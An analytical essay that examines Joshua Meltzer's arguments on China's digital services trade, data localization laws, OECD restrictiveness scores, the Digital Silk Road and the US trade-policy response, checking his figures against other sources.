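# Joshua Meltzer on China's digital trade, data governance and the US response

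## Digital services trade and how Meltzer measures China's strength in it

Joshua Meltzer is a trade scholar who worked for years at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, on where digital technology and trade law overlap. Before that, Meltzer negotiated trade agreements for Australia's foreign ministry and served as a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Washington, according to Melbourne Law School's faculty profile, *Dr Joshua Meltzer*. The Brookings research includes *Governing Digital Trade*, a 2019 article in the World Trade Review. By March 2026 Meltzer had joined Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, according to a note in Anner, Appleton and colleagues' *USMCA Forward 2026*. A cloud company has a stake in data moving freely between countries, though Meltzer's main work on China came out about five years before the move to Amazon.

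That work is *China's digital services trade and data governance*, a short paper Brookings published in October 2020. It was part of Global China, a two-year project that had released more than 70 papers when it ended that month, according to Brookings (2020). Introducing the project's last batch in *Global China*, Chhabra, Doshi and colleagues (2020) wrote that China's growing influence was shifting international rules in its favor in fields from human rights to trade, but that in others, such as foreign use of its currency, its results still fell short of its ambitions.

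Meltzer counts data among the areas where China is getting its way. China sells digital services to the world, many of them built into manufactured goods, and spreads its data rules abroad, partly through the Digital Silk Road (the digital part of its Belt and Road Initiative, covering cables, data centres, telecoms networks and smart cities in other countries). Meanwhile, it keeps its home market largely closed to foreign digital firms. Meltzer thinks this harms the United States and risks splitting the internet into US-led and China-led parts with different rules and standards. He recommends that Washington work out common data rules with its allies and regulate better at home, starting with privacy. Much of his argument assumes that China is strong in digital services trade, and how strong it looks depends on what one counts.

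### What counts as digital services trade

In the Brookings podcast episode *The global competition to govern digital trade* (2020), Meltzer told host David Dollar that digital services trade covers more or less anything a firm can deliver online to a customer in another country, such as IT support or professional advice. He also counted the digital services that manufacturers use as inputs, which cross the border inside the finished product.

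Digital services trade is narrower than "digital trade", which Meltzer told a Senate subcommittee in November 2022 has no agreed definition. In the transcript, the Senate Finance Committee's *Opportunities and Challenges for Trade Policy in the Digital Economy* (2024), he describes digital trade as including online shopping, cross-border data flows and the technologies that depend on those flows. A cross-border data flow is the movement of data from computers in one country to those in another. Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process data in the country where a firm collected it. For example, an accountant in Chicago who does the books for an overseas client needs the client's records to reach Chicago. A localization law may force the accountant to rent computers in the client's country or give up the work.

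Even trade that looks physical can depend on data flows. The World Trade Organization (WTO) recognises four ways of exporting a service. Online delivery falls under cross-border supply, where the seller stays at home, while an American bank that opens a branch in Germany exports through a local presence. But as Meltzer pointed out to the senators, the branch and its head office exchange data all day, so a restriction on data would affect that business too.

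Exported goods can contain services, and the paper gives cars as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, a carmaker might export a car for $30,000, of which $9,000 pays for software, design, data analysis and other services. Customs officers record $30,000 of goods and no services. Statisticians who measure value added, or what each industry contributed to the final price, record $21,000 of goods and $9,000 of services. Economists call the growth of that services portion servicification.

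Meltzer writes that software, sensors and AI supply much of a car's value and attract the fiercest competition. A sensor is arguably a component, so the line between goods and services is blurry. Meltzer also cites a McKinsey estimate that services could bring carmakers up to 30 percent of their revenue by 2030. That estimate differs from the $9,000 figure because it presumably includes what drivers pay after they own the car. If those payments are for a subscription sold online from abroad, they are direct exports.

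### What the services inside goods add to the total

Meltzer testified to the Senate Finance Committee that services make up around 40 percent of total US trade, and that services used to make US goods exports account for around 30 percent of the value of those goods. Meltzer concluded that services account for over 60 percent of total US exports.

The sum doesn't quite get there. If services are 40 percent of exports, goods are the other 60 percent, and services supply 30 percent of those:

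0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58

The total is therefore 58 percent, slightly below Meltzer's figure. Rounding could explain the difference, since a direct services share of 43 percent would bring the total to 60. A more serious problem is that Meltzer gave the 40 percent as services' share of trade, which includes imports, but then used it as their share of exports. The two shares can differ, and the total changes considerably with the share used. If services were 30 percent of exports, the total would be 51 percent.

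The sum also covers all kinds of services, including those sold to foreign tourists and students, and some of these, such as holidays, can't be delivered over the internet. In the same testimony, Meltzer says that 51 percent of US commercial services exports are digitally deliverable, so the digital part of that 58 percent must be much smaller. Still, trade figures that rely only on customs labels miss a large amount of services.

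Mexico is a clearer example than the United States. Meltzer said on the Brookings podcast that services are about 10 percent of Mexican exports on the usual count, and about 35 percent when the services inside manufactured goods are included. Those figures imply that services make up roughly 28 percent of the value of Mexico's goods exports, almost the same proportion as in the United States. Mexico looks like a minor services exporter mainly because it sells so few services directly.

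Meltzer added that about a third of Mexico's digital services come from abroad, and that Mexican firms use them to produce further exports. If imported digital services help manufacturers export, China may be handicapping its own factories as well as protecting its software firms when it keeps foreign suppliers out.

### China's numbers at home

Most of the striking figures in the Brookings paper are about China's home market. Using an OECD classification, Meltzer puts the digital economy at around 6 percent of Chinese GDP in 2018, compared with around 7 percent in the United States, 8 percent in Japan and 10 percent in South Korea. The paper cites a 2019 International Monetary Fund working paper on the subject. China's share is the smallest of the four, but its digital economy is the second largest in the world in absolute size because its whole economy is so large.

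The GDP shares are too uncertain to show whether the United States or China has the more digital economy. At the 2022 hearing Christine Bliss, president of the Coalition of Services Industries, a US business association, put the American digital economy at over 10 percent of GDP in 2021. Three years of growth can't easily explain a rise from 7 percent in 2018. Senator Thomas Carper told the same hearing that the US digital economy had grown by a little over 5 percent a year from 2005 to 2019, against 2 percent for the economy as a whole. At those rates a 7 percent share in 2018 becomes about 7.6 percent in 2021. The pandemic pushed more business online and may account for some of the rest, but much of the gap probably comes from counting different things. One statistician might include only telecoms, hardware and software, and another might add online retail. That choice can move the American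 figure by two or three points, which is more than the one-point gap between the United States and China.

The e-commerce figure is more impressive. Citing a 2017 McKinsey report, Meltzer writes that China accounts for 40 percent of the world's e-commerce transactions, more than France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States combined. *The Digital Trade Opportunity for China* (2023), by the consultancy Access Partnership, still put the share above 40 percent. The figure is good evidence of scale. A firm with that many customers can spread its development costs widely and collect a great deal of data, which Meltzer notes is useful for training AI. But the figure doesn't separate exports from domestic sales, so it includes purchases such as a shopper in Chengdu buying shoes from a seller in Guangzhou.

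Much the same applies to mobile payments, worth $790 billion in China in 2016, or 11 times the American amount. The figure shows that Chinese consumers took to paying by phone very early, but it overstates China's strength in digital finance relative to America's because it excludes American credit card payments, which are also electronic. It was also four years old when Meltzer used it. Neither the payments nor the e-commerce figures show whether Chinese firms could beat foreign ones in open competition, since they mostly haven't had to at home.

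### China's numbers abroad

Meltzer reports that China supplies 32 percent of the world's exports of information and communication technology (ICT) goods, such as phones and network equipment, but only around 6 percent of ICT services exports. The paper gives no year for either number. Meltzer argues that the 6 percent understates China's position because it leaves out the services inside those goods.

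Value-added accounting does raise the estimate of China's services, but it also shrinks the goods figure, which the paper reports falls from 32 percent to 11 percent. China is at the centre of many global value chains, in which firms split production into stages across several countries. A phone exported from a Chinese factory may contain foreign chips and run foreign software, but gross export figures count its full price as a Chinese export. It is inconsistent to use value added to raise the estimate of China's services but gross exports to describe its hardware.

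Meltzer's main evidence for services hidden in goods exports is a WTO estimate that services made up 30 percent of the value of China's manufactured exports in 2015, after growth of 19 percent since 2005. If the growth refers to the share, it was about 25 percent in 2005. Meltzer treats this as part of a wider servicification that China is "driving". The estimate doesn't really support that word, because Meltzer also gives 30 percent for American goods exports, and Mexico's share works out at nearly as much. China differs in the volume of manufactured goods it exports. The estimate also covers services in general, so trucking and wholesaling may count alongside software, and Meltzer doesn't say how much of the total Chinese firms supplied.

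Exports of all services that firms can supply using ICT are a better measure of direct exports than ICT services alone, which are a small part of what firms can sell online. Michael Sutherland, an analyst of international trade for the US Congress, reports that American exports of ICT services came to $84 billion in 2020, while exports of services that firms could supply using ICT came to $520 billion, about six times as much. The larger total includes services outside networking and software, such as insurance. China's 6 percent share of ICT services is therefore weak evidence of its position in the broader category.

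Citing OECD data, Meltzer told the Senate in 2022 that the United States was the world's largest exporter on the broader measure, digitally deliverable services. Meltzer put US exports at over three times those of its "nearest competitor", Germany, and 2.2 times those of the United Kingdom, although by those ratios the United Kingdom is the nearer competitor. The measure is generous because it includes services that could have been delivered digitally but were delivered in person. Still, it is much closer to measuring digital services trade than a count of phones is, and the 2020 paper has no such figure for China. This is the biggest gap in the paper's economic case. Access Partnership, a consultancy, suggested in 2023 that China's digital exports could grow by 207 percent by 2030, roughly tripling, but a growth forecast doesn't show where China ranks.

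The paper makes a strong case that China has a huge digital market and exports many services embedded in its goods, but it offers much less evidence that foreigners buy Chinese digital services directly.

### The 5G head start

Meltzer expected that to change, partly because of 5G. Chinese companies dominated the supply of 5G equipment, and China was installing it quickly at home. Faster connections with shorter delays would make new products practical, including augmented reality and self-driving delivery vehicles. Chinese entrepreneurs could develop these before Western competitors had the networks to test them on. Where a service has network effects, meaning it becomes more useful as more people join, the first company to market may end up with nearly all the users.

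Meltzer first writes in the Brookings paper that early 5G "could" give Chinese entrepreneurs a head start, and later that they "will have" one. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because selling the equipment does not give a country a monopoly on the applications. A developer in Berlin can write software for a Huawei network as well as one in Shenzhen can. The hardware lead is also open to dispute. Meltzer says that Huawei owns the largest share of essential 5G patents "by one measure", and according to the title of the article he cites, the answer depends on how you ask. A head start also lasts only until other countries build their own networks.

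The winner-take-all argument is also in tension with the rest of the paper, because it needs a market that people can join from anywhere. If the internet splits in two, as Meltzer fears, a Chinese service that wins every user on its own side would still not dominate the other.

Some Chinese digital products had done well abroad by November 2022. David Feith, a former State Department official who testified alongside Meltzer, warned the Senate Finance Committee panel about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and said that the Chinese firm DJI dominated the US commercial drone market. These cases support Meltzer's general view that Chinese technology firms can win foreign customers, but they are poor evidence for the 5G mechanism. TikTok already had an American audience in 2020, when the Trump administration tried to ban it. Meltzer's paper from that year was still predicting the 5G advantage,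 so that advantage can't explain the audience.

A fair test of the prediction is whether any service that needs 5G reached Chinese users first and then led in a foreign market open to rivals. None of Feith's examples meets all these conditions, so the prediction is unproven, though two years was not long for new businesses to appear. The closest was Pico, a virtual-reality company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance, but Feith described it as still hoping to compete in the United States.

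## China's restrictions on data and foreign digital services

Foreign firms have had few chances to compete in China's huge digital market. Meltzer's main evidence for this in the Brookings paper is the Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) updates every year. The index runs from 0 for a fully open economy to 1 for a fully closed one. Meltzer writes that China is the most restrictive of the countries compared "across all metrics".

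### How the OECD scores China

Ferencz (2019), in *The OECD Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index*, explains that researchers build the index by checking each country's laws against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether firms must store certain data locally, and scoring 1 for a barrier and 0 otherwise. The questions cover five areas: infrastructure and connectivity (which includes data flows), electronic transactions, payment systems, intellectual property, and a mixed group that includes limits on streaming and requirements to open a local office. The OECD set the weights by asking experts to divide 100 points among the areas, which gave infrastructure and connectivity 55 percent of the total.

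China scored 0.488 for 2018, the highest of 44 countries and far above the average of 0.18. But Colombia, Russia and South Africa scored higher on infrastructure and connectivity, at 0.278 each against China's 0.238. Each barrier in that area adds about 0.04, so those three countries had seven barriers and China had six. Meltzer used a slightly later edition, and perhaps a shorter list of countries. Still, the 2018 scores suggest that China scored highest overall because it had barriers in all five areas rather than because it was the worst in each.

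Colombia can look more restrictive than China on an internet-related measure partly because the OECD's yes-or-no scoring gives a government that blocks a few lawful websites the same mark as one that blocks thousands. The OECD also counts some missing rules as barriers, such as the lack of a law requiring a dominant phone company to connect its rivals' calls.

Missing rules matter even more in the latest ranking, the index for 2025 (OECD 2026), which places China 90th of 129 countries, counting from the most open. The 39 countries below it include Indonesia, Turkey, South Africa and Russia, all of which scored better than China in 2018. Somalia comes last. The OECD's *Digital STRI* page warns that a high (more restrictive) score sometimes reflects a lack of adequate regulation, so some countries may rank below China because they have few digital laws. Comparisons between editions are also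 rough because OECD staff revise the results for earlier years. China no longer looks like the extreme case Meltzer described, but its change in rank doesn't prove that it opened up.

China's average score on the OECD's broader index of services barriers fell by 18 percent between 2014 and 2025, compared with about 6.5 percent for the Asia-Pacific region. According to a Chinese-language country note, OECD's *经合组织服务贸易限制性指数（STRI）* (2024), transport and logistics opened the most, while limits on digital trade grew. In 2025 China still had the tightest rules on film and sound recording among 51 countries, and only Kazakhstan and Vietnam had tighter rules on telecoms. China has become more open to foreign services, but much less so to those that carry information. This pattern supports Meltzer's account better than the headline ranking does.

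### The APEC count and industrial policy

Meltzer also counted each member's restrictions on data flows in Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, and found that China had the most. He writes that China's tightest rules concern security, finance and control of the internet; banks and insurers, for example, must keep their data in China.

Meltzer draws on Ferracane, Lee-Makiyama and van der Marel's *Digital Trade Restrictiveness Index* (2018), which gives China the highest score for restrictions on data, 0.82 out of 1, followed by Russia with 0.63. Their think tank, ECIPE, also keeps a database of individual rules. Its Chinese entries include a 2016 rule that ride-hailing firms must keep user data on Chinese servers, and a 1989 ban on sending state secrets abroad. Most governments forbid the export of state secrets, so that entry is weak evidence of a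 trade restriction. A raw count also gives narrow and sweeping rules equal weight. Kazakhstan has banned the export of personal data since 2016, and that rule probably blocks more trade than several narrow Chinese ones.

Meltzer links these restrictions to industrial policy. A closed market helps China's national champions, the large firms the state favours, by keeping American competitors away from Chinese users. Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan from 2015, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in strategic technologies such as advanced IT and robotics, and keeping foreign suppliers out is an obvious way to reach such a target. But Meltzer shows only that the two policies coexist, not that officials wrote the data rules to help Chinese firms. The Communist Party has other reasons to control information.

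### A payment system under the 2016 Cybersecurity Law

The most important of these rules in 2020 was the Cybersecurity Law, which China passed in 2016. Meltzer (2020) describes its requirements in *Cybersecurity, digital trade, and data flows*, a working paper from May of that year. Suppose, for example, that an American firm wants to sell a Chinese bank a cloud service for processing card payments.

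The law applies to telecoms operators and to anyone who provides products or services over the internet, so it covers the American firm. The bank has heavier duties if its payment network counts as critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems whose failure or loss of data could seriously harm security, the economy or the public. A large bank's network probably counts, but Meltzer criticizes the definition as vague, so the American firm may not know in advance whether it does.

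If the service needs critical network equipment or security products, such as an encryption device in the bank's offices, a qualified institution must test and certify them against Chinese national standards. A firm that designed its device for other markets may have to make a separate version for China.

Operators of critical information infrastructure must store in China the personal data they collect there, along with "important data", a legal category for data that could affect national security, the economy or public welfare. An American payments firm subject to this rule would need servers in China, and might also lose the help of a fraud team in Virginia that spots stolen cards by comparing payments across countries.

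Finally, the bank has to put the purchase through a security review if it might affect national security. Under draft rules from 2019 that Meltzer cites, reviewers would consider whether someone could take control of the infrastructure, how the purchase would affect the defence industry, how the supplier responds to Chinese law, and whether a foreign government funds or controls the supplier.

A Chinese competitor would need the same certificates and local storage, but it would already have servers in China and would have little to fear from the question about foreign governments. The bank might well choose the Chinese service to avoid trouble, even though the law doesn't ban the American one. But a sensible security official in any country would ask most of the same questions about a payment network.

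### Why trade law struggles to separate security from protection

The central problem in Meltzer's working paper is that a rule can be both a reasonable precaution and a favour to local firms, and trade law provides no good way to determine which it mostly is.

WTO members promise to treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones, and to treat all other members' products alike. For services such as payment processing, the first promise applies only in sectors where a country has made a commitment. If China has made one for payment processing, a data storage rule that costs foreign companies more than domestic ones could breach it.

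The rules for goods would apply to the encryption device. China might argue that a device with a higher risk of hacking isn't "like" a safer one, and that it may therefore treat the two differently. But WTO judges mainly ask whether products compete, and Meltzer doubts that the argument would succeed, because buyers often know little about cyber risk and don't bear the full cost of an attack. He expects many cybersecurity measures to breach trade commitments, so governments will need an exception to justify them.

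The WTO's security exception lets a government do what it considers necessary for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, such as military supply or a "war or other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel first interpreted the clause in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian trade crossing Russia. Russia won, but the panel decided that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. The panel took an emergency to mean something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability.

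China's review of bank purchases is a poor fit for the circumstances listed in the clause. It applies at all times to suppliers from friendly and unfriendly countries, because hackers can attack from anywhere on any day. Some legal scholars read the clause loosely enough to cover permanent rules like this. Meltzer replies that almost any cybersecurity measure would then qualify, including protectionist ones. Several newer trade agreements drop the list of circumstances and seem to leave the decision to each government.

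A government can turn instead to the general exception, which covers aims such as public order and privacy. It must show that its measure is necessary, and the other side can propose an alternative that works as well but restricts trade less. In the bank's case, the United States might propose encrypted storage abroad with guaranteed access for Chinese regulators. China could answer that it has intelligence about a threat that encryption wouldn't stop. The United States would then have to defend its proposal without seeing that intelligence. China would also have to show that it hadn't discriminated arbitrarily between countries, although governments nearly always favour friendly countries in their security policies.

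Meltzer thinks governments won't accept this much scrutiny, and that panels would tend to defer to them anyway. The argument seems right, and it applies to the United States as much as to China, since he expects American limits on Chinese technology to face the same problem.

### Meltzer's remedy

Meltzer proposes trade rules specifically for cybersecurity. Governments would first agree on what the term covers. He favours defining it as the protection of information and information systems, which would exclude building up national industries, police access to citizens' data and control of online content. Much Chinese practice would fall outside this definition.

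Governments would then have to base each measure on a risk assessment. The WTO already has such a rule for food safety, which lets governments choose how much risk they accept, including none, but requires them to support their measures with evidence and reasoning. Meltzer would also have governments commit to using international standards where they exist, so the encryption device might not need a separate Chinese version. Laboratories in the exporting country could do the testing. Regulators would also commit to good regulatory practice, which includes consulting those affected, giving reasons and estimating the effect on data flows before a rule comes into force.

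In the bank's case, Chinese regulators would have to explain which attack they feared and how local storage would protect against it. That could be difficult. Meltzer argues that localization can weaken security, because a firm can't look for suspicious patterns across its whole network, and because forcing data into particular places makes a breach more likely and more costly.

A government that may choose to accept zero risk can justify almost any restriction with a competent risk assessment. A government that won't show its intelligence to a trade panel is also unlikely to publish it in such an assessment. Meltzer accepts that any new rules must stay within what governments will let panels judge. Requiring risk assessments would probably work best for ordinary products such as office software and connected fridges. It would help least with payment networks and telecoms, where the disputes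 are most serious.

### How the law has changed since 2020

China has added many laws since Meltzer wrote. The fullest account is Nigel Cory's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026). Cory is a trade consultant and a long-standing critic of data localization.

In 2021 China passed the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Data Security Law gave the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, power over exports of important data. The Personal Information Protection Law set up three ways to send personal data abroad: pass a security assessment by the regulator, get a certificate from an approved body, or file a standard contract. The 2016 law had required operators of critical infrastructure to store data locally. The 2021 laws strengthen Meltzer's account because their duties cover a much wider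 range of companies, such as a foreign retailer with a list of Chinese customers.

China also revised its security reviews in 2021, and regulators can now open one on their own initiative. In 2023 they reviewed the American chipmaker Micron, saying its products raised security concerns for critical infrastructure. Cory notes they never disclosed the facts behind the decision. This is close to what Meltzer had warned about, and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain. The review may also have been retaliation for American limits on chip sales to China.

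In March 2024 the regulator loosened the export rules. Firms could send abroad the data they needed for international trade or to carry out an online shopping contract. A firm outside critical infrastructure could also export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people without using any of the three routes. The threshold for a compulsory security assessment rose from 100,000 people to one million. Free-trade zones went further by publishing "negative lists", and firms there can freely export any data not on the list. By June 2025 five places had issued lists covering 17 industries.

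Those changes make the system less closed than Meltzer describes, at least for smaller firms. Cory considers them commercially insignificant so far, partly because a large company can easily pass the one-million-person threshold in a country with 1.09 billion internet users. None of the exemptions covers important data, which the law defines so loosely that officials can classify data as important after the fact. Little has changed for the American payment firm, which would handle millions of cardholders' records for a bank.

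Enforcement has become tougher. In September 2025 Chinese authorities penalized the fashion house Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, with fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for severe violations. They also extended the law to any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, so an American cloud firm might now face penalties for something it did in the United States.

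### Protection, security or political control

The Dior case supports Meltzer's claim that China restricts data flows, but it doesn't fit the idea that China does so to help its own technology firms. Dior sells handbags and perfume, so it's hard to see which Chinese technology firm gained when Dior got into trouble over a customer list.

Other facts suggest that protectionism isn't the main purpose. A company with data on more than a million users needs a security review before it lists its shares abroad, and this rule mostly burdens Chinese firms. Cory explains that the Cyberspace Administration grew out of the Party's propaganda system and that President Xi Jinping chairs the commission above it. Such a body is likely to put control ahead of protecting domestic firms.

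China's own data market has suffered as well. The government wants firms to trade data as they trade other inputs, and values the data industry at 5.86 trillion yuan in 2024. Yet by mid-2023 the exchanges in Shenzhen, Guiyang and Guangzhou had each only just passed one billion yuan in trades. Cory blames this partly on security rules that stop data from circulating. The harm to China's own market suggests that these rules are not meant simply to enrich Chinese firms.

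Other countries also want data kept at home. The OECD found that 46 of the 129 countries in its digital index require some data to be stored locally, and that the number with local storage or processing rules had nearly doubled in a decade. Many governments have passed privacy laws over the same period, and China's privacy law applies to Chinese companies as well as foreign ones.

Meltzer's case doesn't depend entirely on motive. A foreign supplier loses a bank's business whether officials wanted to help a Chinese competitor or to monitor payments. Another test in trade law is whether a less restrictive rule would have worked, and it is fair to apply that test to sincere security measures too. Motives can also be mixed. Meltzer gives the example of WAPI, a Chinese standard for wireless networks that grew partly out of real security concerns but shut out foreign equipment when China made it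 compulsory. The evidence fits a weaker version of Meltzer's claim, in which China's main aim is control and protecting domestic firms is often a welcome side effect.

### Can the Chinese state take what companies hold?

In the Brookings paper, Meltzer raised a fairly narrow concern about state access, that officials could use security rules to demand a foreign firm's source code (the human-readable instructions behind its software) and that Chinese competitors might end up with it. Meltzer wrote that the rules "could" be used this way but gave no case in which they had been.

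Cory goes much further, concluding that the Chinese state can access any data a Chinese company holds, including data from abroad, whenever it wants. Cory's reasons are that China's National Intelligence Law obliges firms to cooperate with the intelligence services, that no independent court can refuse a request, and that nobody has to report that a request was made.

Critics can object that having a legal power doesn't show that China uses it. Cory concedes that public evidence isn't enough to determine whether China is deliberately gathering foreign data through its companies. Chinese firms with customers abroad also have a strong commercial reason to resist handing over data, because they could lose those markets if a leak were proven. The state is also less uniform than the argument implies. Cory cites research that found some city branches of the Cyberspace Administration prioritized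 surveillance and others the local digital economy.

Cory answers that secrecy is the problem. If nobody has to disclose requests, outsiders can learn very little from a lack of known cases. That uncertainty is a good reason for a foreign ministry to avoid a Chinese cloud service, because a single request could do serious damage. But it gives little reason to think requests are common, since there would also be no known cases if they were rare.

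The argument also helps Beijing. If a supplier's home laws are enough to exclude it, even without evidence of misuse, Chinese reviewers may ask whether Washington could compel the American payment firm to hand over cardholders' records. Cory would reply that American agencies need warrants or court orders and face public oversight. That is a real difference, but a Chinese bank may doubt that an American judge would put its customers' privacy ahead of American security.

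## China's influence on rules abroad and the response Meltzer recommends

Most of the rules described so far apply to firms that do business in China. Meltzer argues in his Brookings paper that China's approach to data is also spreading to other countries through the infrastructure Chinese companies build there and the international bodies that write technical standards. If so, an American payments firm could one day face a process like China's in Nairobi or Jakarta.

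### What comes with a Digital Silk Road project

China announced the Digital Silk Road in 2015. Meltzer writes that China had invested over $80 billion in Digital Silk Road projects by 2019, and that the networks, data centres and smart cities (cities with linked cameras and sensors for policing, traffic and other services) "come with Chinese standards".

In *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, a study for the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) explain how the sales work. A Chinese state bank may lend the money, often on condition that the buyer spends at least half of it on Chinese goods. One company can then supply the hardware, software and maintenance together. Ecuador used Chinese state loans to buy its national emergency-response system from Chinese contractors, and the system now has more than 4,000 cameras. Anything a buyer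 adds later has to work with the existing equipment, so the first supplier has an advantage in the next contract.

A representative of Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, told CNAS researchers that Huawei kept raising its prices, at one point by 7 percent in a year. Safaricom had few alternatives in the short term because its network depends on Huawei's closed technology.

The Digital Silk Road is less centrally planned than the $80 billion figure suggests. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that at least 146 countries have signed agreements to join the wider Belt and Road Initiative, but only 16 have signed one for the digital part, and none since 2020. Only about 10 percent of the digital projects received direct state-backed loans between 2015 and 2022. The Chinese government subsidizes companies at home and helps them with diplomacy, but the companies choose most of the projects themselves.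 Meltzer doesn't explain which projects the $80 billion covers, and the total could change a lot depending on whether it includes ordinary commercial sales.

### Influence in standards bodies

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets devices from different companies work together, such as a Samsung phone and a Nokia tower. Engineers, mostly from companies, write the 5G standards in committees of the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, works on other standards. Meltzer writes that China has placed officials in senior ITU posts, supports Chinese engineers in the working groups, and promotes its own proposals on facial recognition and internet-connected devices.

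A company gains when a standard includes its patented technology, because rivals must pay royalties or redesign their products. Chilukuri and Scanlon count more than 5,000 Huawei submissions to standards bodies in 2022, against fewer than 2,000 papers to 3GPP from Qualcomm, the most active American company. Qualcomm also held only about a quarter as many leadership posts as Huawei. But the number of submissions is a poor measure of influence, and Chilukuri and Scanlon concede that Qualcomm puts quality ahead of quantity.

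A bigger difficulty for Meltzer's argument is that technical standards differ from data rules. A 5G standard fixes how a phone and a tower exchange signals, while national law determines whether a bank may send customer records abroad. Facial recognition standards are closer to data rules, since they could specify what personal details a camera system records, but local law would still determine who may see them.

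### Who would pay for a divided internet

Meltzer repeats a prediction by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that the internet will split in two. Meltzer adds that the two sides might also use different 5G standards and radio frequencies.

On the Brookings podcast, David Dollar worried about the many small countries that wouldn't want to tie themselves to one big economy. Meltzer agreed and raised the same concern about small businesses. Neither explained why size matters, but fixed costs are probably the main reason. Suppose the internet split in two, and serving each half cost a software firm $100,000 a year in separate servers, certificates and lawyers. That would be 10 percent of sales for a firm that sells $1 million a year, and 0.01 percent for one that sells $1 billion. The small firm would probably pick one side and give up its customers on the other. A small country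 would have even less choice, because few suppliers will make a special version of a product for its market.

So far, countries that the United States and China compete over have used technology from both. In Kenya, Chinese companies supply much of the network equipment and many of the phones. But according to the Kenya volume of CNAS's *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (2025), Microsoft, Google and Amazon together hold half of the cloud market, and Alibaba holds 6 percent. Kenya also has the third-highest share of ChatGPT users in the world. A Kenyan office worker may well use an American AI model over a Huawei network, which is evidence against a clean split between American and Chinese technology.

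### Does buying the equipment bring the rules?

Kenya is also a useful test of whether countries that use Chinese equipment adopt Chinese-style data rules. Huawei launched its first African project there in 1998, and in 2014 it worked with Safaricom to install 1,800 surveillance cameras across Nairobi. In 2019 Kenya passed a Data Protection Act that introduced local storage requirements, which is roughly consistent with Meltzer's theory.

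However, the same law largely follows the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to D4D Hub's *Data Center Market Brief Kenya*. The storage requirements may partly follow China's example, but the Kenyan government's desire for a domestic data centre industry could explain them just as well.

An article in Domino Theory makes a better case for Chinese influence. It notes that Nairobi's camera system doesn't seem to have changed significantly since the act passed, and concludes that the new regulations accommodated the infrastructure instead of restraining it. This is plausible, although a government that wanted to keep the cameras for its own reasons would have done the same. Wu found in *Beyond Dominance* that the Chinese firms see their business as adapting to Kenyan demands, while they gradually make their customers more dependent on them.

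Southeast Asia has no clear pattern either. Cory reports that Chinese platforms held about half of the e-commerce market across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024. Yet John Lee of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says Thailand has a data transfer law similar to the GDPR and no general localization rule. The Philippines has no broad rule, though banks and government bodies may have to store data locally. Indonesia is harder to classify because a 2019 regulation requires local storage, but the country's first comprehensive privacy law didn't add to that requirement, a decision welcomed in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's data privacy law avoids costly and misguided localization* (2022). This is a rough test, since online shopping isn't the same as network equipment, but it shows that a large Chinese presence doesn't guarantee Chinese-style rules.

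Local politics may sometimes create an opening for Chinese companies. When India's government was pushing for localization, Alibaba Cloud's general manager there called it "a big opportunity". Cory argues that Chinese platforms promote localization as a selling point, while American firms lobby against it. This promotion could strengthen a policy that a government already favours.

The evidence is stronger for surveillance. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, helped Venezuela build a national database that tracks citizens' payments, welfare benefits and voting history. Pakistan began testing a national firewall with Chinese technology in 2024. But governments that already want to watch their citizens have more reason to buy such systems. Chilukuri and Scanlon, who are hawkish on the Digital Silk Road, accept that its political effects depend on how a country uses and governs the technology.

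Diplomacy is a more direct way for China to change other countries' data laws. In March 2026, China launched the World Data Organization, a Beijing-based body with more than 200 members, including companies and universities, from over 40 countries. The organization can't make binding rules, but it plans to recommend standards and train officials. So far, it is good evidence of China's ambition but not of its success. Cory sees it as part of a long campaign for a China-friendly order in digital policy, but warns that it may come to nothing, like China's earlier initiative on cross-border data flows.

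### Trade commitments on data

Meltzer first recommends that Washington keep writing data rules into trade agreements, as it was already doing in 2020. The main model is the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). Article 19.11 protects cross-border data flows, and Article 19.12 stops governments from making firms locate their computers in the country as a condition of doing business there. The agreement also limits demands for source code, since a company may stay out of a market if it has to hand over its software. A US-Japan digital trade agreement has similar commitments. All these commitments have exceptions for legitimate public purposes.

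China hasn't signed either agreement, so neither opens its market. They do make it harder for other countries to copy China. If Mexico passed a broad data localization law, for example, it would risk a trade dispute with the United States, its largest export market. But the countries most tempted by localization are the least likely to sign. Meltzer notes that China, India and Russia had already limited what the G20 group of large economies could agree on about data.

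### Interoperability and the problem with Europe

Even close allies have different privacy laws, so Meltzer also recommends interoperability, meaning arrangements that let data move between countries whose rules differ. One example, the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, certifies that companies meet a shared privacy standard. It launched in June 2025 with members including Japan, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Certifying companies is less demanding than getting every country to pass the same law, but each government still has to trust the certificates.

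Europe is the hardest case. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and in July 2020 its highest court struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement many American companies relied on. Meltzer pointed out on the podcast that Japan and Canada had both promised the United States free data flows, but neither made that promise in its trade agreement with the EU. He concluded that the EU was the obstacle. The EU did propose a rule on data flows at the WTO, but with an exception so broad that Meltzer thought it would often undermine the rule.

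Meltzer's plan relies on a group of allies large enough to set the rules. Without Europe, the group would lose one of the world's three biggest markets, and the one whose privacy law other countries most often copy. The Jakarta Post lists Brazil, India and China among the countries with data laws modelled on the GDPR. Countries looking for strict privacy rules already have a democratic example to follow, so Meltzer may overstate how much the lack of an American example has helped China.

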